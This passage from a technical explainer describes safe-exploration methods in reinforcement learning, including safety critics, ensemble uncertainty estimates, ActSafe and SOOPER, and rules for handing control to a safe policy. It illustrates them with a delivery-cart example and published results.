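- runs with high predicted reward, which can reveal bad behavior that the model wrongly rewards
- runs with low predicted reward, which provide examples of danger
- runs unlike any that the person has already labeled.

It also favors realistic runs, because people cannot judge a sequence of events that makes no sense.

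Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in a simple navigation task with a trap in one corner. During training, the agent started in the opposite corner, so methods that relied on its real runs never learned about the trap. In the test, it started near the trap. ReQueST identified all the unsafe states and its agent never entered one, while agents trained by the earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But a program took the place of the person, and the model of the environment was learned from random runs, which could themselves be unsafe. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), which announced the work, adds that such a model can be hard to obtain for visually complex environments.

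Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, addressed these weaknesses. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena carefully to provide data for the model. Judging imagined runs took another ten hours. People drew a curve to show how good each moment was, with negative values when the agent was near the edge, instead of choosing labels. The original three labels worked badly, partly because only about ten of the first 500 imagined runs showed the agent eating an apple.

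ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary trial and error. People caused all of these falls by mistake while exploring the arena. The trial-and-error agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to fall. It ended up better at the task, eating all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. Rahtz and colleagues repeated the training without the runs that included a fall, and the resulting agent was about as safe. It had learned to avoid the edge from people's judgments of what being near the edge looked like.

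This will not work for every danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between safe and broken. People must also be able to recognize danger, and someone must already be able to explore safely, which takes rare skill with a helicopter.

### When the estimate is too low

A critic can underestimate the cost of an action because it has little data on that action. The exploring policy makes this worse because it favors actions with high reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to pick those whose cost the critic has underestimated.

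Conservative Safety Critics, the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, push the estimates up where such mistakes are likely. They train the critic to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The last term is the ordinary training error, with $y$ as the target from the recursion. The term in large brackets becomes smaller when the critic predicts more risk for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and less for actions in the data. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

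If the critic can adjust every estimate separately, one can solve for the minimum. Let $\beta(a)$ be the share of recorded steps in a given state that used action $a$, and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the policy chooses it now. The minimum is then at

$$Q(a)=y(a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

Suppose the cart drove on in 20% of the recorded cases and braked in the rest, but its policy would now drive on 60% of the time. The targets are 0.05 for driving on and 0.02 for braking, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The policy now drives on three times as often as in the data, so that estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.09. It brakes half as often, so that estimate falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The average over the policy's choices rises from 0.038 to 0.058. The critic's estimate is therefore cautious for the policy as a whole, but it can still be too low for a single action.

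Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including driving around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. The agent used the critic to reject risky actions and had no separate safe policy. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and earned about as much reward or more. Some failures remained even with the critic's estimates raised and the allowed probability of failure set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the critic early in training, before it had enough data.

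### When the estimate is too high

If the predicted cost of a safe place is too high, the agent stays away and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. One remedy is to use the critic only in some states. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), the agent first checks whether its current state is safe. If it is, the agent can take any action its policy proposes. The agent checks the action as well only if the state is unsafe, so caution near a hazard does not restrict exploration elsewhere.

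Overestimation can also weaken the signal that a policy learns from. Many algorithms improve the policy by following the slope, or gradient, of the predicted cost. For the cart, the slope shows whether steering slightly further left would raise or lower the predicted cost. If the critic's predictions were too high by the same amount at every steering angle, the slopes would still be correct. But if it predicts a cost of 0.3 at every angle, the slope is zero and the policy can't learn which way to steer.

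Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics flatten the predictions in this way. Their Uncertain Safety Critic adds caution mainly where the critic is uncertain. For each recorded step, it calculates a score

$$u=g^{\top}\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g .$$

Here $g$ lists how the critic's prediction for that step would change with each of the critic's parameters, and $g_i$ is the same list for step $i$ in the training batch. The small term $\delta I$ keeps the calculation stable. If ten steps in the batch affect the critic in the same way and the others do not, $u$ is about 0.1. If a step is the only one of its kind, $u$ is about 1, so rare kinds of experience get high scores.

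The weight on caution is $\log(1+u)$, and it doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. In the example, the weight is about 0.10 for the common kind of step and 0.69 for the rare kind, or 1.39 if the rare step's predicted cost is above that average.

More caution in uncertain places does not reduce the critic's uncertainty about them. After each update, the method therefore picks the steps with the highest scores and estimates each one's cost from the nearest steps that the critic predicts with confidence, giving closer ones more weight. It then moves the critic towards these estimates, limiting how far its predictions can change. This works if cost varies smoothly, but a small hazard between two safe places could get a cost that is too low.

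Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations and about 83% less error in the cost gradients, though both figures depend on the comparison. The 83% comes from CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the gradients was 0.58 with an ordinary safety critic, 0.10 with the new one, and 1.95 with a conservative one. The last result supports the claim that general caution distorts the gradients.

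The 40% figure comes from CarButton1, where a car has to reach the correct button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. The average cost per episode fell from 9.50 to 6.02, but the 9.50 was for an agent with no safety mechanism. The table compares the three kinds of critic during training, with average reward first and average cost second.

| Task | Budget | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
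|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

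The Uncertain Safety Critic earned the most reward in four of the six tasks, but its cost was not always the lowest, and it exceeded the budget in four tasks. The conservative critic earned more reward than the ordinary one in four tasks despite its poor gradients, which complicates the case against conservative critics. Bethell and colleagues ran each method only five times and the results varied widely, so the small differences in cost may be due to chance.

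They then tested each trained agent in ten further runs per task. On CarGoal2, the agent with the Uncertain Safety Critic had an average cost of 20.3, four times the budget, though the agents with the other two critics did worse. The agent with the Uncertain Safety Critic completed every run of both button tasks. The agent with the ordinary critic had a cost of zero on CarButton2 but never completed the task.

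## Using uncertainty both to explore and to hold back

The Uncertain Safety Critic uses uncertainty to make an agent more cautious, whereas an exploration bonus uses it to send the agent where it has the most to learn. Some methods use the same uncertainty estimate, σ, for both purposes, so both depend heavily on how σ is measured.

### Measuring epistemic uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity from similar cases and attaches an error bar to each prediction. The designer chooses a kernel, $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ should vary together. In the theory behind ActSafe, As and colleagues use a Gaussian process to predict the next state, so an input is a state and an action. After measurements at $n$ inputs, the variance at a new input is

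$$\sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^{\top}\big(K_n+\tau^2 I\big)^{-1}k_n(x).$$

Here $k(x,x)$ is the variance before any data. The list $k_n(x)$ contains the kernel's value for $x$ paired with each measured input, the matrix $K_n$ contains the values for all pairs of measured inputs, and $\tau$ is the typical error of one measurement. The subtracted term is large when $x$ resembles inputs that the agent has measured. The formula gives a $\sigma$ that depends on which inputs the agent has measured, but not on the results of those measurements.

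The same formula works for a single number, such as the expected cost of the shortcut. The cart starts with σ = 0.10. Suppose each short visit to the shortcut's first metres gives a rough estimate of the risk there, from braking distances and the gaps between people, with a typical error of 0.10. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the risk in the first metres and the risk of the whole shortcut. After $m$ visits,

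$$\sigma^2=0.10^2\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{m}{m+1}\right).$$

If $\rho=1$, ten visits reduce σ from 0.10 to 0.03. If $\rho=0.5$, even an unlimited number of visits leaves σ at 0.087, because the rest of the shortcut may differ considerably from its beginning.

Gaussian processes are hard to scale to camera images and large datasets, so researchers often use an ensemble of neural networks instead. Each network starts from different random weights and may train on a different sample of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formulas for an ensemble of $M$ networks. For a single predicted number, they are

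$$\mu(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose four of the cart's five networks predict a cost of 0 for the shortcut and the fifth predicts 0.25. The average is 0.05 and σ is 0.10. After some visits, the five predictions might be 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. The average is still 0.05, but σ has fallen to about 0.03.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the networks in an ensemble learn to make the same predictions where they have data and differ elsewhere. Disagreement between them is therefore a sign that an input is unfamiliar. A single network doesn't provide this sign, and the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that single networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

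An ensemble can also separate lack of knowledge from chance. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network predicts a range of outcomes instead of one. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) explain that the width of each range represents chance, while disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. If all five networks predict a collision on 5% of trips, they agree, so σ is zero.

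### Novelty is not the same as uncertainty

A novelty measure scores how unfamiliar a state is, most simply by counting visits. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) uses a score proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state the agent has visited $n$ times, so the score after a hundred visits is a tenth of the score after one.

Counting does not work for camera images, since two images are almost never identical. Random network distillation instead uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs for the states that the agent visits. The predictor's error is small in familiar states and usually larger in new ones, so it serves as a novelty score.

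Random network distillation has a close mathematical connection to predicting costs or next states, although the two seem to have little to do with each other. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks of the same design, half the squared distillation error has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble. Real networks are finite, so the match is only approximate.

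However, the scale of a novelty score is arbitrary. Doubling the target network's outputs would double the errors without changing how much the agent has learned. A novelty score can therefore rank places to explore, but a designer cannot simply add it to a predicted cost of 0.05 and compare the sum with a budget.

The choice of uncertainty measure also affects how well an agent explores. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis made a simulated robot vary its actions more when uncertainty was high. On a two-legged walking task, it earned an average reward of 745 with random network distillation and 413 with a measure of disagreement between value estimates. On a humanoid task, random network distillation did worse, earning 313 compared with 512 for the disagreement measure.

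### What a calibrated estimate is

For safety, the size of the error bar matters as well as the ranking. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so its 90% ranges should contain about 90% of outcomes. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) notes that an overconfident model can cause a robot to collide while following a plan that looked safe, and an underconfident one can stop it from getting anything done.

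Proofs about safe exploration use a stricter definition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value $f(x)$ must satisfy

$$|f(x)-\mu_n(x)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every episode $n$, where the multiplier $\beta_n$ depends on the confidence required. The definition rules out error bars that are too small but not ones that are too large. An agent with enormous error bars would meet it and might never leave the depot.

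A Gaussian process meets this condition if the true function is as smooth as the kernel implies and the designer knows a limit on the function's complexity. A patch of oil on an otherwise dry floor could break the smoothness assumption, because grip would change more abruptly than the kernel allows. According to *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), the assumption of a calibrated model is common and crucial, and without it there is no proof that epistemic uncertainty guides exploration well.

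In the cart example, if errors are bell-shaped, the true cost lies below the predicted cost plus $\beta\sigma$ about 84% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta=2$. But with $\beta=2$, the cart would need fifteen visits to allow the shortcut. Ten are not enough, since 0.05 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.11. The rest of the example uses $\beta=1$.

### Why the two uses do not cancel out

An agent that uses σ in both ways adds it to the reward and to the cost:

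$$\text{maximize the expected total of } r+\lambda_r\,\sigma\quad\text{while the expected total of } c+\lambda_c\,\sigma\ \text{is at most } d .$$

The weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ set the sizes of the bonus and the penalty. If the agent combined reward and cost into one score, $r+\lambda_r\sigma-w(c+\lambda_c\sigma)$, the net weight on uncertainty would be $\lambda_r-w\lambda_c$. The agent would always seek uncertainty if this weight were positive, always avoid it if the weight were negative, and ignore it if the weight were zero.

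With a separate budget, the agent uses the penalty to rule out plans and the bonus to rank the rest. Suppose the cart can also go a few metres into the shortcut to look, then turn back and take the long route.

| Plan | Predicted cost | σ | Pessimistic cost | Within the budget of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Look into the shortcut, then take the long route | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Yes |
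| Whole shortcut | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |

Driving the whole shortcut would earn the largest bonus, but its pessimistic cost is over the budget. Of the other two plans, looking into the shortcut has the larger bonus, so the cart does that. After ten visits, σ for the whole shortcut is 0.03. If the predicted cost is still 0.05, the pessimistic cost has fallen from 0.15 to 0.08, which is within the budget. The cart can now drive the whole shortcut and finds that the return is 10, not 5.

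The safe set has grown because the data ruled out some of the worse possibilities, although the shortcut is no safer than before. If the predicted cost after the visits had been 0.12, the shortcut would have stayed outside the safe set however small σ became.

An agent that explores only in search of reward might never make these visits. Investigating the shortcut takes extra time and earns less than taking the long route, so even an agent optimistic about rewards has no reason to do it. Standard optimistic methods leave out this need to enlarge the safe set, according to As and colleagues. Wendl and colleagues likewise argue that an agent may have to collect data where it expects little reward, because the best policy can lie outside the set of policies it can currently show to be safe.

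The SOOPER method also applies the bonus and the penalty to different policies. The bonus raises the reward for the exploring policy, while the penalty raises the estimated cost of handing control to the safe policy. Uncertainty therefore encourages exploration only while that estimated cost stays within the allowed limit.

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis use uncertainty only to encourage exploration. In one version of their method, the agent varies its actions in proportion to uncertainty divided by a learned expected cost. For the shortcut, this ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2. If the cost estimate were wrongly low, at 0.01, the ratio would be 10, and the cart would explore more where its estimate was wrong. In their safety tests, the agents had already learned a safe policy for states next to the dangerous ones, which gave them some protection against such mistakes.

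### ActSafe, step by step

ActSafe is a clear example of how to enlarge the safe set, because it separates exploring from pursuing reward. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe and a model of how the environment changes. In its idealized form, it then repeats the following steps:

1. **Find the plausible models.** ActSafe keeps every model of the environment whose predictions lie within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the average prediction for every state and action. A model that fails this test in any episode stays excluded, so the set $\mathcal M_n$ can only shrink.
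2. **Work out the worst-case cost.** For a policy $\pi$, this is $P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f)$, where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost if model $f$ is correct. If the true environment is one of the plausible models, the true cost cannot be higher than $P_n(\pi)$.
3. **Enlarge the safe set.** ActSafe adds a new policy $\pi$ if the safe set already contains a policy $\pi'$ for which $P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$. The term $D$ is an upper limit on the extra cost of switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. It depends on how much their actions differ and on how quickly costs and next states can change with the action.
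4. **Choose the most informative safe policy.** ActSafe looks for the policy in the safe set, and the plausible model, that give the largest expected total of σ over an episode. It ignores the task reward.
5. **Run the policy and update the model.** The new data reduces σ, which rules out more models.

Suppose the cart's safe set contains a policy that turns back after two metres, with a worst-case cost of 0.05. Turning back after three metres could add at most 0.03, so that policy's worst-case cost is 0.08 and it joins the set. Turning back after five metres could add 0.07, for a total of 0.12, so that policy is excluded for now. If more data reduces the worst-case cost of the two-metre policy to 0.03, the total for the five-metre policy falls to 0.10 and it joins too.

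After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches from seeking uncertainty to maximising the task reward. It chooses the policy in the safe set whose worst-case reward across the plausible models is highest. The theory gives a number of episodes after which the safe set is large enough for this policy to be nearly the best the agent can reach by expanding the set in this way.

Wendl and colleagues criticize the separate exploring stage because the agent must learn a policy unrelated to its task and may perform very badly in the meantime. SOOPER therefore adds the exploration bonus to the task reward from the start. The cart would explore the shortcut while making deliveries, instead of surveying for weeks first.

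### From the idealized method to a practical one

No computer can check every plausible model and every policy when states and actions are continuous, so As and colleagues approximate most of the steps.

| | Idealized ActSafe | Practical ActSafe for camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Source of σ | Gaussian process | Disagreement in an ensemble of neural networks |
| Plausible models | All models within the error bars in every episode so far | The networks in the ensemble |
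| Pessimistic cost | Highest cost under any plausible model | Predicted cost plus λσ at each step |
| Safe policies | Policies close enough to one already in the safe set | Any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget |

Each network in the practical version is a recurrent state-space model, which compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The program simulates a policy with these networks and adds λσ to the cost of every simulated step. A large enough λ would make the total an upper limit on cost, but As and colleagues choose λ by tuning, so they have no proof that it is large enough.

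The program then improves the policy with an algorithm whose penalty grows without limit as the pessimistic cost approaches the budget. This keeps the policy some distance inside the budget. The algorithm's own guarantee requires unbiased cost estimates, and As and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally meet this requirement.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) describes CERL, a forerunner of ActSafe that uses the ensemble pessimistically in a different way. Instead of adding λσ, it evaluates a policy with each network and uses the highest cost. For the five predictions in the cart example, this gives 0.25 before the visits and 0.09 after them, compared with 0.15 and 0.08 for the average plus σ. CERL improves the policy within the safe set but does not seek data to enlarge that set, as ActSafe does. This search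 for data is ActSafe's main addition.

CERL's worst-case estimate is a true upper limit if at least one of the networks is correct. The CERL paper acknowledges that this condition is hard to verify. It is also unlikely to hold with only a few networks, because the real environment will hardly ever match one of them exactly. In practice, both methods depend on the networks' disagreement being about as large as their error.

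### When the networks agree and are wrong

Pessimism is supposed to stop a policy from exploiting what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the model's blind spots, but it fails if the uncertainty estimate σ is small there.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well disagreement matches error in a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's designers subtract the disagreement from the reward when they train a policy on the model's predictions. For predictions of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect.

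The published ensemble's σ was far too small. If σ were calibrated and the errors followed a bell curve, 68% of them would be smaller than σ. Only 16% were smaller than σ for predictions one step ahead, and only 4.6% for predictions of up to 100 steps. To reach 68%, σ would have to be 6.6 times as large for one step and 31 times as large for up to 100 steps.

This matters much more for holding back than for exploring. An exploration bonus can work as long as σ ranks places correctly by uncertainty, but pessimism needs σ to be the right size. If the cart's σ of 0.03 were too small by a factor of 6.6, correcting it would raise the pessimistic cost of the shortcut from 0.08 to about 0.25, far above the budget. A larger λ could correct for a constant factor, but no single λ can correct for one that grows with the length of the prediction.

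Singh traces part of the problem to the ensemble's design. The networks share 89% of their parameters, so they cannot disagree about anything the shared part fails to represent. The program also feeds the average prediction back to all five networks at each step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the fraction of errors smaller than σ over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. ActSafe avoids the averaging problem because it continues from the prediction of one randomly chosen network.

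Separately trained networks were less overconfident than networks with shared parts, but still overconfident. In a small comparison on four recorded stretches of movement, their squared error one step ahead was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 7.6 times for networks with shared parts. All of Singh's data comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and he did not train a policy, so the results do not show how much harm the errors would do. But these conditions were ordinary for the robot, and the results give little reason to expect better estimates in unfamiliar conditions.

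*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) cites a finding that long simulations with recurrent state-space models, the kind of network ActSafe uses, drift towards situations that are common in the training data. The networks agree there, so disagreement shrinks while the simulation moves further from what would really happen. For the cart, a simulated skid might gradually turn into normal driving, with all five networks in agreement.

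*Nothing to Disagree About* finds that disagreement between networks does not reliably indicate error in robot models built on image features that stay fixed during training. If the features leave out something important, such as whether the floor is wet, every network lacks the same information. More data of the same kind would make the networks agree but would not correct the resulting errors.

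Researchers can try to correct σ by comparing predictions with new measurements. Singh calculated a separate correction for each prediction length from nine episodes and tested it on a tenth episode. This fixed the share of errors smaller than σ, but over 100 steps only 84% of errors were smaller than 2σ, when 95% should have been. The remaining large errors are the most likely to cause an accident. The correction worked in only 72 of 180 comparisons when models were tested on episodes they had not trained on.

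Such corrections also need data from the situations where the agent will use them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that unfamiliar states are, by definition, not available beforehand, so its method uses familiar data to set the threshold for treating a state as unfamiliar. This limits how often the robot mistakes a familiar state for an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the opposite mistake, which is more dangerous.

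Ensembles can still be useful for control despite these results. Wendl and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement gave reliable uncertainty estimates in their experiments. Better calibration also does not always produce better behavior. *HopCast* (2025) introduces a method designed for calibrated predictions, but ordinary probabilistic ensembles did better on two of its control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm.

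One way to depend less on the exact size of σ is to use it as a boundary. Frauenknecht and colleagues train a policy on simulated steps and stop the simulation when σ rises above a threshold. For safe exploration, they count leaving the "certain area", where σ is below the threshold, as a failure, like a crash. The area grows as the agent collects data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, the thresholds come from the model's own training data, so if every σ were too small by the same factor, the thresholds would shrink too. These thresholds do not help where all the networks make the same mistake, because σ is then low and the agent treats the place as familiar.

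A strict boundary can also leave a robot unable to work. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested UNISafe, a method that treats states with high disagreement as unsafe, on a robot arm working near a vase under conditions that differed from those in training. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it often did not finish the task because disagreement kept crossing the threshold and the safety policy kept taking over, which stalled the arm. The paper's own method uses recent observations to estimate how wrong the model is. Its safety policy moved the arm away from the vase until the estimated danger fell, then returned control to the task policy.

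## Deciding when the safe policy takes over

At each step the exploring policy proposes an action, and the switching rule determines whether the agent takes it or follows the safe policy instead. The published rules compare different quantities with the limit, so a number that is acceptable under one rule can be far too high under another.

### Which future the estimate describes

The same limit on a critic's estimate can mean different things, because the estimate depends on which policy acts afterwards. Suppose the cart is about to enter a crowded aisle, and a collision has a cost of 1.

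| What happens after the cart enters | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| The exploring policy drives to the end of the aisle | 0.30 |
| The two policies share control under the switching rule | 0.08 |
| The safe policy takes over after one step and backs out | 0.03 |

The critic's estimate could be 0.03, 0.08 or 0.30, and all three can be correct at once. With a limit of 0.10, the cart may enter under the first two estimates but not the third.

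The figure of 0.03 means that the cart will still have a way out after one more step. The exploring policy may keep driving, so this figure doesn't predict how the trip will go. The figure of 0.08 does, but it depends on the limit. If the designer lowers the limit, the safe policy takes over sooner and the true risk falls, so the critic has to learn a new value.

A fixed limit can also become more or less strict in effect as the critic learns. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a safety critic on records from several simulated environments with different physics, then adapted it to a new environment with a much smaller set of records. Most of the records showed violations, so the critic at first predicted the risk of following the policies that had caused them. It became less pessimistic as it learned from the agent's behavior in the new task. Luo and colleagues welcome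 this, because the agent is most cautious when it has the least experience of the new task. Records of careful driving could instead make the critic too optimistic about a clumsy new policy.

### A fixed limit at each step

The rule in Recovery RL is the simplest that uses a critic. The agent takes the exploring policy's action $a_t$ if

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon,$$

and otherwise takes the recovery policy's action. $Q_{\text{mix}}$ is the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes $a_t$ and the two policies then share control under this same rule. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher estimate, which adds some caution, but the rule has no separate term for uncertainty.

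In a block-lifting task, the method had relatively few violations over a range of values of $\varepsilon$. Methods that subtract a penalty for risk were more sensitive to the size of the penalty.

The rule does not count cost from earlier in the episode. This does not matter in Recovery RL's tasks, where the first violation ends the episode. But in a task where small costs add up, the cart would face the same limit after nineteen scrapes as after none.

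### Extra risk compared with the safe policy

SAILR compares the proposed action with what the safe policy would do in the same state. The safe policy takes over if

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t)-Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{safe}})>\eta .$$

$Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the expected future cost of taking an action and then following the safe policy, $a_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the safe policy's action, and $\eta$ is the largest extra cost the designer allows at one step. Researchers call the difference on the left an advantage, although here a positive value means a higher expected cost.

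This comparison helps when the cart is already in a risky place. Suppose even the safe policy has a 0.12 probability of a collision from there. A fixed limit of 0.10 would block every proposal, including one that raised the probability only to 0.121. SAILR's rule would permit that proposal if $\eta$ were 0.004, because blocking it would lower the probability by only 0.001.

The extra costs also add up conveniently. The expected cost of a whole trip equals the safe policy's expected cost from the start plus the expected sum of the extra costs at each step. Over $T$ steps, the total is therefore at most

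$$V(s_1)+T\eta ,$$

where $V(s_1)$ is the safe policy's expected cost from the start. The cart's safe policy costs 0.02 and its budget is 0.10, so on a trip of twenty steps it can allow $\eta=0.08/20=0.004$ per step.

The drawback is that the rule spreads the allowance evenly. If one junction adds 0.01 and the rest of the trip adds nothing, the rule blocks the cart at the junction even though the total is only 0.03. The calculation also needs correct values of $Q_{\text{safe}}$, because an error of 0.004 at every step could double the allowance.

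### Cost so far plus the cost of getting out

SOOPER's rule includes both the cost already incurred and the agent's uncertainty. Without discounting, the exploring policy may act while

$$c_1+\dots+c_{t-1}+\tilde Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

$\tilde Q_{\text{safe}}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action once and then following the safe policy. As in ActSafe, the program adds a multiple of σ to the predicted cost of every step.

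Under SOOPER's rule, each action only has to leave a way out whose cost fits within the agent's remaining budget, so the exploring policy's whole plan does not have to be safe. Wendl and colleagues point out that the agent can therefore visit places the safe policy would avoid. ActSafe, by contrast, approves a complete policy before the episode starts. With SOOPER, a cart could move into the shortcut a metre at a time as long as the cost of backing out stayed low enough, even if it could not yet show that driving the whole shortcut was safe.

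The rule also does not depend on how the exploring policy learns. Wendl and colleagues combined it with CRPO, an algorithm for constrained problems that has no safety guarantee of its own during learning. The combination was safe during learning, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER and ended with less reward.

### Rules that do not predict future cost

In one version of the method of Yang and colleagues, the exploring policy acts while

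$$c_1=\dots=c_{t-1}=0 .$$

The guide takes over after the first cost and acts until the end of the episode. This rule needs no critic, so a critic's errors cannot affect it. But the budget must cover the first cost and any the guide incurs afterwards. If the cart's untrained exploring policy collides on one trip in three, the expected cost per trip is at least 0.33, however well the guide drives after the collision.

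With this rule, the agent stayed within the budget throughout training in three Safety Gym tasks whose budgets allowed some unsafe steps. The exploring policy was also learning to imitate the guide, which could have explained the result, so Yang and colleagues repeated the training without the switch. That agent exceeded the budget early in training.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MASE, which predicts only the immediate cost. The agent may take an action $a$ if

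$$\mu(s_t,a)+\Gamma(s_t,a)\le b_t .$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted cost of this one step, $\Gamma$ is a bound on the prediction's error, and $b_t$ is the remaining budget. If no action passes the test, the agent makes an emergency stop, which returns it to the start. The budget in MASE applies to every run, not to the average over runs.

Wachi and colleagues argue that immediate cost is easier to predict than total cost, because it does not depend on the path the agent takes later. But the rule gives little warning. When the cart is moving at full speed one metre from a shelf, every available action may lead to a collision. MASE then depends on a stop that works instantly. In some applications, a person could stop the agent. Wachi and colleagues say that where this is too expensive, the agent would have to learn a policy for returning to the start, which they leave to future work.

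### The worst tenth of outcomes

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* bases its rule on bad outcomes instead of the average. Its critics predict a range of possible results if the safety policy takes over, and the rule uses the mean of the worst 10%. Let $R(s,a)$ be this mean after action $a$ in state $s$. Control changes hands at two thresholds:

$$\text{safety policy takes over if } R(s_t,a_t^{\text{safe}})>u,\qquad \text{exploring policy resumes if } R(s_t,a_t)\le l .$$

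The threshold $l$ for resuming is no higher than the threshold $u$ for taking over. In most of the experiments, $R$ is the number of steps the safety policy would need to return the system to a safe region, such as the states in which a pole is nearly upright and nearly still.

If $R$ measured collision cost, it could not be compared with a budget for expected cost. Suppose the cart collides on 5% of its trips through the shortcut. Half of the worst tenth of trips then end in a collision, so $R$ is 0.50. On the long route, the cart collides on 2% of trips, so $R$ is 0.20. Both values exceed the budget of 0.10, although the routes' expected costs, 0.05 and 0.02, are within it.

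More data would not help. If the true collision rate is 5%, $R$ stays at 0.50 after a million trips, while SOOPER's pessimistic estimate falls towards 0.05.

### The cart at the fork

To compare the rules, suppose that the cart cannot turn back once it is more than a few metres into the shortcut, so it must decide at the fork whether to take the whole shortcut. As before, the predicted cost is 0.05, and σ is 0.10 on the first trip and 0.03 after ten short visits. The designers also add a cost of 0.04 for scraping a shelf, and in the last column the cart has scraped one on its way to the fork.

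| Rule | First trip | After ten visits | After ten visits and a scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit: 0.05 ≤ 0.10 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Extra risk: 0.05 − 0.02 ≤ 0.08 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| SOOPER: cost so far + 0.05 + σ < 0.10 | Long route (0.15) | Shortcut (0.08) | Long route (0.12) |
| Switch after the first cost | Shortcut | Shortcut | Long route |
| Worst tenth: 0.50 ≤ 0.10 | Long route | Long route | Long route |
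| MASE: cost of the turn itself ≤ remaining budget | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |

The extra-risk rule allows 0.08 here because the trip has only one decision. MASE permits the turn into the aisle because that step harms nobody, and it would test each later step separately.

On the first trip, the true cost of the shortcut could be 0.15. Only SOOPER's rule avoids that risk at first and then permits the shortcut once the cart has learned enough.

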